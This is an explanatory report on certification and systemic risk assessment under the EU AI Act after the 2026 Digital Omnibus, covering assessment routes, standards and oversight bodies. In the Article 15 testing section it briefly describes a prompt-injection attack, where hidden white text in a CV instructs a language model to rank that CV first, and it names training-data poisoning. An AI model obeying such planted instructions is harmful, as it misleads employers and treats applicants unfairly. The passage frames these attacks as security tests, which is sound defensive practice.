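# Certification and systemic risk assessment under the EU AI Act, and the skills national authorities need

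## What does the AI Act require to be checked, and who does the checking?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, and its requirements are stricter where the risk is higher. The Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four risk levels. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring. It sets transparency requirements for systems such as chatbots and leaves the rest largely unregulated.

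The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act in July 2026. (The Council represents the governments of the member states.) The regulation moved the main deadlines for high-risk AI and gave the Commission more of the supervision, so descriptions of the Act written before then are often wrong on both points.

### Systems and models

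The Act distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose AI models and regulates both. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current text. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can integrate it into many different systems. The large language models behind today's chatbots are a familiar example.

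According to Recital 97 of the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), an AI model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The European Commission says in an FAQ that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will itself be an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface.

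Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a recruitment tool and places it on the market, and a bank uses the tool to sort job applicants. The tool is an AI system, and it will normally count as high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The laboratory's product is a model rather than a system, so it is not a high-risk AI system however capable it is, though it may fall under a separate set of duties for the most capable models.

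Recital 97 notes that developers may modify or fine-tune a model into a new one, so a firm that adapts somebody else's model may take on a model provider's duties as well as its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of existing definitions, finds that older terms fit modern language models poorly and proposes replacements. The definitions matter for enforcement because the Act gives model providers and system providers different obligations and, for the most part, different supervisors.

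### The two checks

High-risk AI systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and remote biometric identification. It can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws. This applies if the system is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an independent third party.

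The compliance checker from artificialintelligenceact.eu (2025) lists toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and machinery as examples of Annex I products. The machinery example is out of date because the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly and the sector's own law has to incorporate the AI requirements instead.

The AI Act requires a systemic risk assessment for the most capable general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale along the chain of products built on them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: cyberattacks, incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, AI that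 escapes human control, manipulation that harms people, and damage to fundamental rights. The amount of computation used in training is the main initial indication that a model counts as one of the most capable.

A conformity assessment checks whether a system with a stated purpose meets a list of requirements. A systemic risk assessment has no single intended use to start from, so the developer has to work out which large-scale harms the model could contribute to, how likely and how severe they are, and what to do about them. It also does not end in a certificate. Passing one check does not remove the need for the other. In the recruitment example, the laboratory's findings about cyberattacks do not show whether the software firm's tool treats applicants fairly.

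### Who does what

The Act spreads the work over six kinds of actor:

- The provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name.
- The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as the bank does in the example; a public body can be a deployer too.
- A notified body is an independent organisation that carries out conformity assessments and issues certificates in those cases where the law calls for an outside assessor.
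- The notifying authority is the national authority that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies.
- The market surveillance authority is the national authority that checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections or withdrawal.
- The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and certain AI systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own model and those inside very large online platforms and search engines.

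The Act uses "national competent authority" for both notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that a notifying authority chooses and supervises the organisations that assess AI systems, but does not assess systems itself. Those organisations must be independent of the companies whose systems they assess. They are called "notified bodies" because the notifying authority notifies the Commission and the other member states that it has designated them.

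| | Conformity assessment | Systemic risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A high-risk AI system | A general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Who performs it | The provider, or a notified body where the law calls for one | The provider of the model |
| Who verifies it | The market surveillance authority, once the system is on the market; the AI Office for systems under its supervision | The AI Office |
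| Who can punish | The market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems under its supervision | The Commission, through the AI Office |

The left-hand column involves less outside certification than the word might suggest. The European Parliament and Council note in recital 43 of the Omnibus that, among Annex III uses, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. The firm with the recruitment tool will therefore assess its own product. The first outsider to examine that assessment may well be a market surveillance authority, after employers have started using the tool, and perhaps only because somebody complained. Outside assessment is much more common for regulated products such as medical devices, but it is done by notified bodies rather than civil servants in a ministry.

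The right-hand column lists no national authority, because national authorities neither assess systemic risk nor supervise its assessment. Article 55, as reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires the company that provides the model to evaluate it and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The AI Office supervises how the provider does this, since the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The AI Office can ask for access to a model and run its own evaluations, but the provider must still produce the assessment.

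National authorities evaluate the risks of particular AI systems on the market. These are easy to confuse with systemic risks, but the word "systemic" has nothing to do with the "system" in "AI system". According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authorities can intervene when an AI system poses a risk, obtain the provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and impose penalties. They can also support the AI Office, and what they learn about systems may be useful to it, but this does not make them supervisors of models.

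### The product-safety model behind the Act

The Act divides the work of conformity assessment in the way the EU has for decades with toys, lifts and many other goods. Unlike with medicines, a regulator does not approve the product before it goes on sale. The process has four steps.

The legislature first writes essential requirements into law. These describe the result a product must achieve and mostly leave the technical solution open. The AI Act, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not set a single figure for products as different as a credit-scoring tool and a surgical robot.

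The Commission then asks European standardisation organisations to turn the requirements into detailed technical specifications, called harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements it covers. This is known as the presumption of conformity. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show that the product meets the requirements without the help of this presumption.

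The third step is the conformity assessment, after which the provider affixes the CE marking, the two letters found on chargers and toys across Europe. Under the Act, the provider uses this marking to indicate that the system conforms to the law. People often mistake it for an official seal of approval, but a notified body may not have been involved.

Public authorities then check products after sale. Much of the protection depends on these checks, since no authority has approved the product in advance. The provider must also keep collecting information about how its system performs in use. If something is wrong, the authority can have the system corrected, withdrawn from the supply chain or recalled from users. The state's role before sale is to approve certifiers, while companies and private or semi-private assessors check the products.

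AI fits this model poorly in at least two ways. First, software changes after sale, so the Act has to deal with changes that nobody planned for in the original assessment (a "substantial modification"). Second, the Act protects more than physical safety. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths and damage to property, as product law usually would, but also breaches of the EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Inspectors who test products such as lifts have not usually had to check for discrimination.

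The rules for general-purpose models follow the product tradition only in part. Providers do not affix a CE marking, and no harmonised standards for these models exist yet. The European Parliament research service's timeline note *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested such standards. Providers can instead use the voluntary Code of Practice of 2025 to show that they comply, but the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

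### When the rules apply, and why some of them are late

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the changes that the Omnibus made. For the two checks, four dates matter:

- 2 August 2025: the rules on notified bodies and the duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply. Member states also had to designate their national authorities by this date.
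- 2 August 2026: the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules against model providers.
- 2 December 2027: the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III begin to apply.
- 2 August 2028: the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I begin to apply.

At the end of 2026, systemic risk assessment is already mandatory. The European Commission puts the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's global annual turnover, and the AI Office can also restrict a model or take it off the market. Conformity assessment under the Act is still a year away for the first group of systems, although member states should already be designating the bodies that will carry it out.

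Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally get extra time to comply, until 2 August 2027 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). High-risk systems that are on the market before the rules for them start to apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

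The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. In recital 2 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to delays in the technical standards and in member states' governance and conformity assessment frameworks. In recital 40 they add that common specifications and alternative guidance were not available in time either. They argue that keeping the original timetable would have endangered the effective application of the rules and raised costs without justification.

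The record supports both complaints. The Commission asked the standardisation bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but they missed both dates, according to the European Parliament note. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, after the legislature had granted the delay. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for designating authorities, Marcelin counted eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points. A country missing from the list may still have chosen an authority, since the Commission was working through the notifications, but eight is still a low number.

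(Sources disagree about when the Omnibus was adopted. The regulation carries the date 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The Parliament's timeline note gives 29 May. The regulation's own footnote puts the Parliament's position at 16 June and the Council's decision at 29 June, so the May date is almost certainly an error.)

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who had already criticised the Act for asking too much of high-risk systems, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". This seems broadly fair of the requirements themselves, since a provider of recruitment software faces nearly the same list as before, sixteen months later. It is less fair of who supervises whom, because the Omnibus moved work from national authorities to the AI Office and took machinery out of the Act's direct reach. The new dates are also fixed. In recital 40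 the legislature tells the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but the requirements will start to apply in December 2027 even if they are not ready.

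## How is a high-risk AI system assessed before it is sold?

Article 43 of the AI Act gives providers three routes for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The route depends mostly on why the system counts as high-risk:

| Why the system is high-risk | Route | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking) | Internal control under Annex VI | The provider |
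| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | Internal control or Annex VII, depending on the standards the provider has applied | The provider or a notified body |
| Annex I, Section A (such as medical devices, toys and lifts) | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |

Every assessment route has largely the same requirements, but the routes differ in who examines the evidence, how closely, and whether anyone checks again later.

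### Internal control: the CV-screening tool

The recruitment tool from the earlier example takes the simplest route. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places software that screens CVs and ranks candidates under point 4(a) of Annex III, along with AI agents that also schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for this whole part of the annex. The provider can pay a consultant to review its work, but it can't get a certificate under the Act, because the procedure doesn't provide for a notified body.

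Annex VI takes up less than a page. The provider carries out three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system is the set of written procedures by which the firm designs, tests and monitors its AI.
2. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that its design and development process, and its monitoring of the system after sale, match the documentation.

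Most of the work goes into the documentation. Annex IV, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the rest of the amended Act, requires a description of the system's purpose and design choices, the origin of the training data, the measures for human oversight, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider of the CV tool also has to record how accurate the tool is for particular groups of people and whether it could discriminate. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Annex IV into questions for this kind of product. The questions include how the provider identifies relevant changes and how complaints from employers lead to corrections.

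The firm in the example did not train the language model inside its tool, so it can't answer all of this alone. Annex IV requires the firm to explain how it used or modified other companies' pre-trained systems. Article 25(4), as amended, requires the firm and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and help the firm needs to comply. Free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt from this requirement.

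AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, published a practical guide to these steps. It advises providers to give the checks to qualified staff who know the system, and to run trials and tests where reading documents is not enough. The provider must keep a full record for the market surveillance authority. The assessment is over once the provider completes the three checks, even if nobody outside the firm has seen it.

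### Annex VII: remote biometric identification

A remote biometric identification system picks people out, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Its provider may choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. (Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing.)

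The provider must use a notified body if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist, or if it has not applied the standards in full. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part. The first harmonised standard covers only quality management, so the choice between self-assessment and a notified body is theoretical for now. As the other standards arrive, a company could put face recognition on the market without any outside assessment.

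With a notified body, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice. It hands over the documentation of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems that this covers, and the technical documentation for each. It also declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and sends the provider a reasoned decision. The provider must report any later change it intends to make to the quality system, and the notified body decides whether to reassess.
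3. The provider lodges a further application for the particular AI system, and the notified body examines its technical documentation.
4. Where relevant and necessary, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. This can be remote access, for instance through a software interface.
5. The notified body can demand more evidence or more tests. If the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
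6. As a last resort, the notified body can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. It must give reasons, and it must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of verification. Trade-secret and intellectual-property law still apply.
7. If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". If not, it refuses and gives detailed reasons. Where the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again.
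8. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically to see whether it still follows the approved quality system. It may visit the premises and test certified systems again. Annex VII does not fix how often these audits take place.

The order of steps 4 to 6 affects what an assessor learns. Data come fairly early and the model comes last, so many assessments may end without the assessor looking inside the model. The assessor can still run tests from outside, and these matter most for many questions, such as error rates across groups of people.

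A provider that fails the assessment can appeal, or change the system or its documentation and apply again. It can't easily switch to a more lenient notified body, because notified bodies must tell each other about refusals.

Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for Annex I systems. The notified body can extend them after a reassessment, each time for up to the same maximum period. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. If the notified body closes down, its certificates can remain valid for nine months if another notified body agrees in writing to take them over. The new body must complete a full assessment within that time.

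### Where a public authority steps in before sale

Under Annex VII, a provider normally chooses its own notified body. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. AESIA notes that this may be a data protection authority. This is the main case in which a national authority certifies AI itself, and the authority has to do everything in the list above. For systems intended for EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor acts as the notified body.

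Article 75(1e), which the Omnibus added through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the AI Office responsible for outside assessments of the high-risk systems it supervises. In practice these will mainly be biometric systems. The Commission must have notified bodies carry out the assessments on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly.

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority may allow a particular system onto its national market before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission lasts for a limited period, and the authority may grant it only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. The Commission and other member states then have 15 days to object. In urgent cases the police can start using a system and request permission afterwards, but if the authority refuses,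 they must stop at once and discard the results. For products under Section A of Annex I, only the exceptions in the product's own law apply.

### Products with their own law: diagnostic imaging software

Software that helps radiologists find tumours on scans can be sold as part of a medical device. The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk, and the higher classes generally need to be assessed by a notified body. If the device needs this assessment, the AI in it counts as high-risk, and the AI requirements become part of the same assessment, so the manufacturer goes through one procedure instead of two. The notified body applies the device rules, and it also assesses the quality system under Article 17 and uses the Annex VII powers over data, tests and models. According to AESIA, the follow-up for medical devices includes annual audits, unannounced visits and recertification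 every five years.

Article 43(3) governs this route, and its wording has changed twice. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) mapped the procedures available under each product law and found that many involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality system. The original Article 43(3) did not fill this gap because it added only a review of documentation. The Commission's 2025 proposal added the quality audit but dropped the documentation review. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that an assessor could then, in some cases, have approved the organisation without testing the AI at all. The adopted text requires both the quality audit and the documentation review.

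The new paragraph also covers systems that fall under both product law and Annex III, for which the provider follows the product-law procedure. Triage software in an emergency department, for example, can be a medical device and also have a use that Annex III lists.

Some product laws, such as those for toys and certain boats, let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product has a high-risk AI component keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, such a manufacturer will in practice have to go to a notified body.

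This second change also supports the view of Jacobs and colleagues that a product can contain high-risk AI even if its manufacturer may avoid third-party assessment. A product's AI counts as high-risk only if the product "is required" to undergo that assessment, so one could argue that a toy whose maker may avoid the assessment never contains high-risk AI. Jacobs and colleagues rejected that reading because it would leave the rule about AI standards with nothing to apply to. The amended text mentions high-risk products whose manufacturers can still choose a procedure without a third party, which fits their view. It is less clear who audits the quality system in such a case, because the relevant points of Annex VII are written on the assumption that a notified body is involved.

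The rules leave a gap for most custom-made medical devices, which need no third-party assessment even in the higher-risk classes. Jacobs and colleagues show that AI in these devices therefore does not qualify as high-risk through the product-law route, so that route imposes neither the high-risk requirements nor the assessment.

The Omnibus may also reduce the requirements for some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that particular AI Act requirements need not apply in full.

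Machinery no longer follows the Article 43 route, and the AI requirements must apply under the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. That regulation already requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, so an adaptive system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near will still need outside assessment.

### Declaration, CE marking and registration

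Whatever the route, the provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. The declaration states that the system conforms and that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. It also names the standards applied and any notified body involved. Where several EU laws require a declaration, as with the imaging software, one document covers them all.

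The provider then adds the CE marking, which can be digital if people can easily reach it through the system's interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters CE. A buyer can therefore tell whether a notified body was responsible, since a biometric system that went through Annex VII will carry a number and the CV tool will carry only the letters.

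Providers of Annex III systems must also register themselves and their systems in an EU database before sale. Each entry describes the system's purpose and basic logic, and includes the declaration and any certificate. Public authorities that deploy such systems register their use too. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead, while those for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the EU database. The imaging software does not need an entry if it is high-risk only because of product law.

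### When the system changes

An assessment covers the system as it was at the time. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system. A modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose. Recital 128, quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The recital is slightly stricter than the definition because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance.

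When a system keeps learning after sale, the resulting changes do not count as substantial if the provider described them in advance and explained in the technical documentation how the system would stay compliant. The firm with the CV tool could plan regular retraining within stated limits, but it would need a new assessment before using the tool to decide on dismissals.

Many changes fall between these cases and are harder to classify. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes to data, risk controls, user interfaces and instructions as relevant to conformity, but the classification of many of them depends on whether they make the system less compliant. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system whose provider retrains it overnight for about a month during an epidemic, adds fairness constraints and alters the explanations it gives. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays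 stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Ferrario's test, which compares a system's function and its standards of trustworthiness over time, suggests that it is a new system unless the provider had planned the changes. This test is philosophical rather than legal, but it leads to the same practical question of what the provider wrote down beforehand.

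AI agents make this harder because their behaviour can change while they run, even without an update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace these changes.

A provider with an Annex VII certificate must tell its notified body about any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides for itself whether a change requires a new assessment.

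### The dispute over self-assessment

Most Annex III systems, including those for law enforcement and migration, will go through internal control. Jacobs and colleagues think this is too weak. Their main complaint is that Annex VI asks for a single check, with no equivalent of the surveillance audits in Annex VII. If a system keeps learning, or if nobody can fully predict its behaviour, one inspection says little about how it will perform two years later. An assessor would need to see how the organisation deals with problems, and to come back. (All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which vets certifiers, so they know the subject well but are not disinterested. The article gives their own views.)

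The provider must still monitor the system after sale, but no outsider regularly checks whether it does.

One argument for self-assessment is that the provider knows its own data and design, while an outsider would have to learn them largely from documents the provider wrote. Certifiers have mostly worked on physical safety and may not be better than the provider at spotting unfair hiring. Notified bodies are also not independent in every sense. Jacobs and colleagues report that other scholars criticise the use of private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess.

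Assessors are also scarce. AESIA reports that Spain has a single notified body for medical devices, and that approval has taken 6 to 12 months on average, with waits now reaching 18 months. Sending every recruitment and credit-scoring tool through a similar queue would delay many products or push notified bodies towards superficial work. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend Annex VII to other Annex III systems, but requires it to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

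Finally, defenders point to market surveillance and liability after sale. The provider has signed a declaration that the system complies, and the CE marking does not protect the provider against product liability claims.

Experience can't settle the matter until the high-risk rules apply. The scarcity argument looks strong for the first years but weaker as a permanent answer, since capacity can grow if there is demand. The expertise argument doesn't really address the critics' main point, because a provider may understand its system better than anyone and still have little reason to re-examine it once the product sells.

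Much therefore depends on market surveillance, and authorities need to know which systems to check. Under internal control, the provider judges whether its system complies and whether a later change is substantial. It may also have judged earlier whether the system is high-risk, because Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on this exemption must still register the system, but since the Omnibus it no longer has to include a summary of its reasons. An authority can ask for the full reasoning, but it must first choose which systems in the database to ask about.

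Article 43(6) allows the Commission to apply only parts of Annex VII, a middle option between the present arrangement and full certification. The Commission could, for example, require periodic outside audits for recruitment and credit-scoring systems while leaving the assessment before sale to the provider.

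## What is a high-risk system tested against?

All assessment routes test a high-risk system against the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which contain almost no numbers. Article 10, for example, requires data that are "sufficiently representative", but does not specify what this means for a CV-screening tool or a face recognition camera. The Act leaves much of that detail to technical standards. Most of these are unfinished, so for now providers have to work it out themselves.

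### From seven articles to things an assessor can examine

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's lifetime. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, takes measures against them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The evidence for this is a risk file. An assessor can pick one risk, for example that the CV tool marks down people who took time off to raise children, and check in that file what the provider did about it, how it tested the measure and who accepted the remaining risk. The provider must test against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand, so an assessor should object to a threshold that first appears after the results.

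Under Article 10, the provider has to know where its data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, which biases it looked for and what is missing. The evidence consists of data descriptions, labelling instructions and bias analyses. A typical test checks how well the data match the people on whom employers will use the tool. In another, a second team relabels a random sample and the tester counts the disagreements. To compare groups, the tester must know who belongs to which, and the Act allows providers to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose under strict conditions. The firm with the CV tool bought its language model, so it has to rely on what the supplier discloses about the model and on tests of the finished tool.

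Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the assessor can test by choosing one reported figure and asking the provider to reproduce it with the same model version and data. The Omnibus simplified the documentation duties of small and medium-sized firms and of slightly larger "small mid-caps", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must at least show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. To test the logs, the assessor can try to reconstruct from them how the system produced an old output, or provoke a fault and check whether they record it.

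Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. An assessor can test these instructions by giving them to recruiters who have never seen the tool and asking what a given score means. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand, disregard, override and stop the system. An assessor can confirm from the design documents that there is an override button, but not that people use it. Because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right, a better test is to mix wrong outputs in with the right ones and count how many the overseers catch.

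Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the evidence is mostly test reports. For accuracy, the tester uses data that the developers did not use in training and breaks the results down by group. For robustness, the tester makes the input worse or changes something that should not matter, such as the lighting in a photograph or the file format of a CV. For cybersecurity, the tester attacks the system. For example, the tester can hide white text in a CV that instructs the language model to rank that CV first, as a candidate might. Other attacks corrupt the training data or alter an image slightly so that the system misreads it.

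### Harmonised standards and where they stand

The articles do not set a pass mark for these tests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards, and interested parties can comment during a public enquiry.

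The Commission then reviews the finished standard against a checklist, which it describes in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and objectively verifiable. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, with an annex that maps the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

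The FAQ explains that once a standard is cited, following it gives a provider a presumption of conformity, and public authorities bear the burden of disproving conformity. The European Commission's standardisation request limits the presumption to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A provider that follows a future standard on logging, for example, will be presumed to conform on logging but not on accuracy.

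One standard has come through this process, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, reports that CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* also reports the citation, which the Commission announced on 19 October. The presumption of conformity therefore does apply. (The European Parliament note gives October as the month of publication, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced the publication in July. October is when the standard gained its legal effect.)

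BSI, the British standards body, links the standard EN 18286 to Article 17, which covers the provider's quality management system (*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). A firm that follows the standard has evidence that it works in an orderly way, but it still has to make its own case on the accuracy of its product and the other matters in Articles 9 to 15.

The other standards were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures" to make key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts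 to finish six of the most delayed drafts. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If the other standards are finished by the summer of 2027, the Commission could, at that pace, cite them before the Annex III requirements start to apply that December, but providers would have little time to use them.

### Common specifications and ISO certificates

Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications as a fallback if no suitable standard is expected to be cited in the Official Journal and, for example, the standardisation bodies miss their deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are a little harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

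CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline twice, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". The Commission might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if finished standards failed its review. Guidance can help a provider decide what to do, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

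Certification bodies already offer certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation. The auditor examines the organisation's policies, responsibilities and internal reviews, but does not measure the error rate of any particular product. A customer could easily mistake the certificate for proof that a product complies with the Act, when the firm with the CV tool could hold one and still sell a tool that ranks women lower.

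The certificate doesn't settle whether the organisational requirements are met either. The Commission compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, because the management systems they describe have different purposes and the two texts define risk differently. The ISO standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) had listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the published standards they expected to be harmonised with the Act.

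### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards, and that the public could see neither the minutes nor the experts' affiliations. It also wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

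The Commission answered by citing a questionnaire within JTC 21, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is a weak answer to the complaint. The Commission itself says that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, so outsiders can't check the figure, and an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission is more convincing when it says that the work needs people with industry expertise.

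The two sides also disagree about when a standard becomes law. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but not for drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On that reasoning, the public is now entitled to read EN 18286 but not the committee's records of how it was drafted.

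The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standardisation bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office published this request on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

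The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission has limited power over these private organisations. However, the law on standardisation may change. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012.

### Testing a facial emotion recognition system

A provider that can't wait for the standards can use one of the existing assessment catalogues. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried this with software that recognises emotions in faces, which Annex III lists as a high-risk use. The software is part of RIOT, an art installation that films visitors with a webcam and changes the on-screen story with their expressions. The catalogue comes from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and works like a detailed questionnaire. It covers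 fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness because they lacked time.

They first rebuilt the installation's old model, because nobody maintained the original any more. The rebuilt model chose between anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But its confidence in its answers was only about 27%. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the options, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options (ln 4, or about 1.386). The model therefore rated all four emotions as almost equally likely. The documentation had reported accuracy and did not reveal this.

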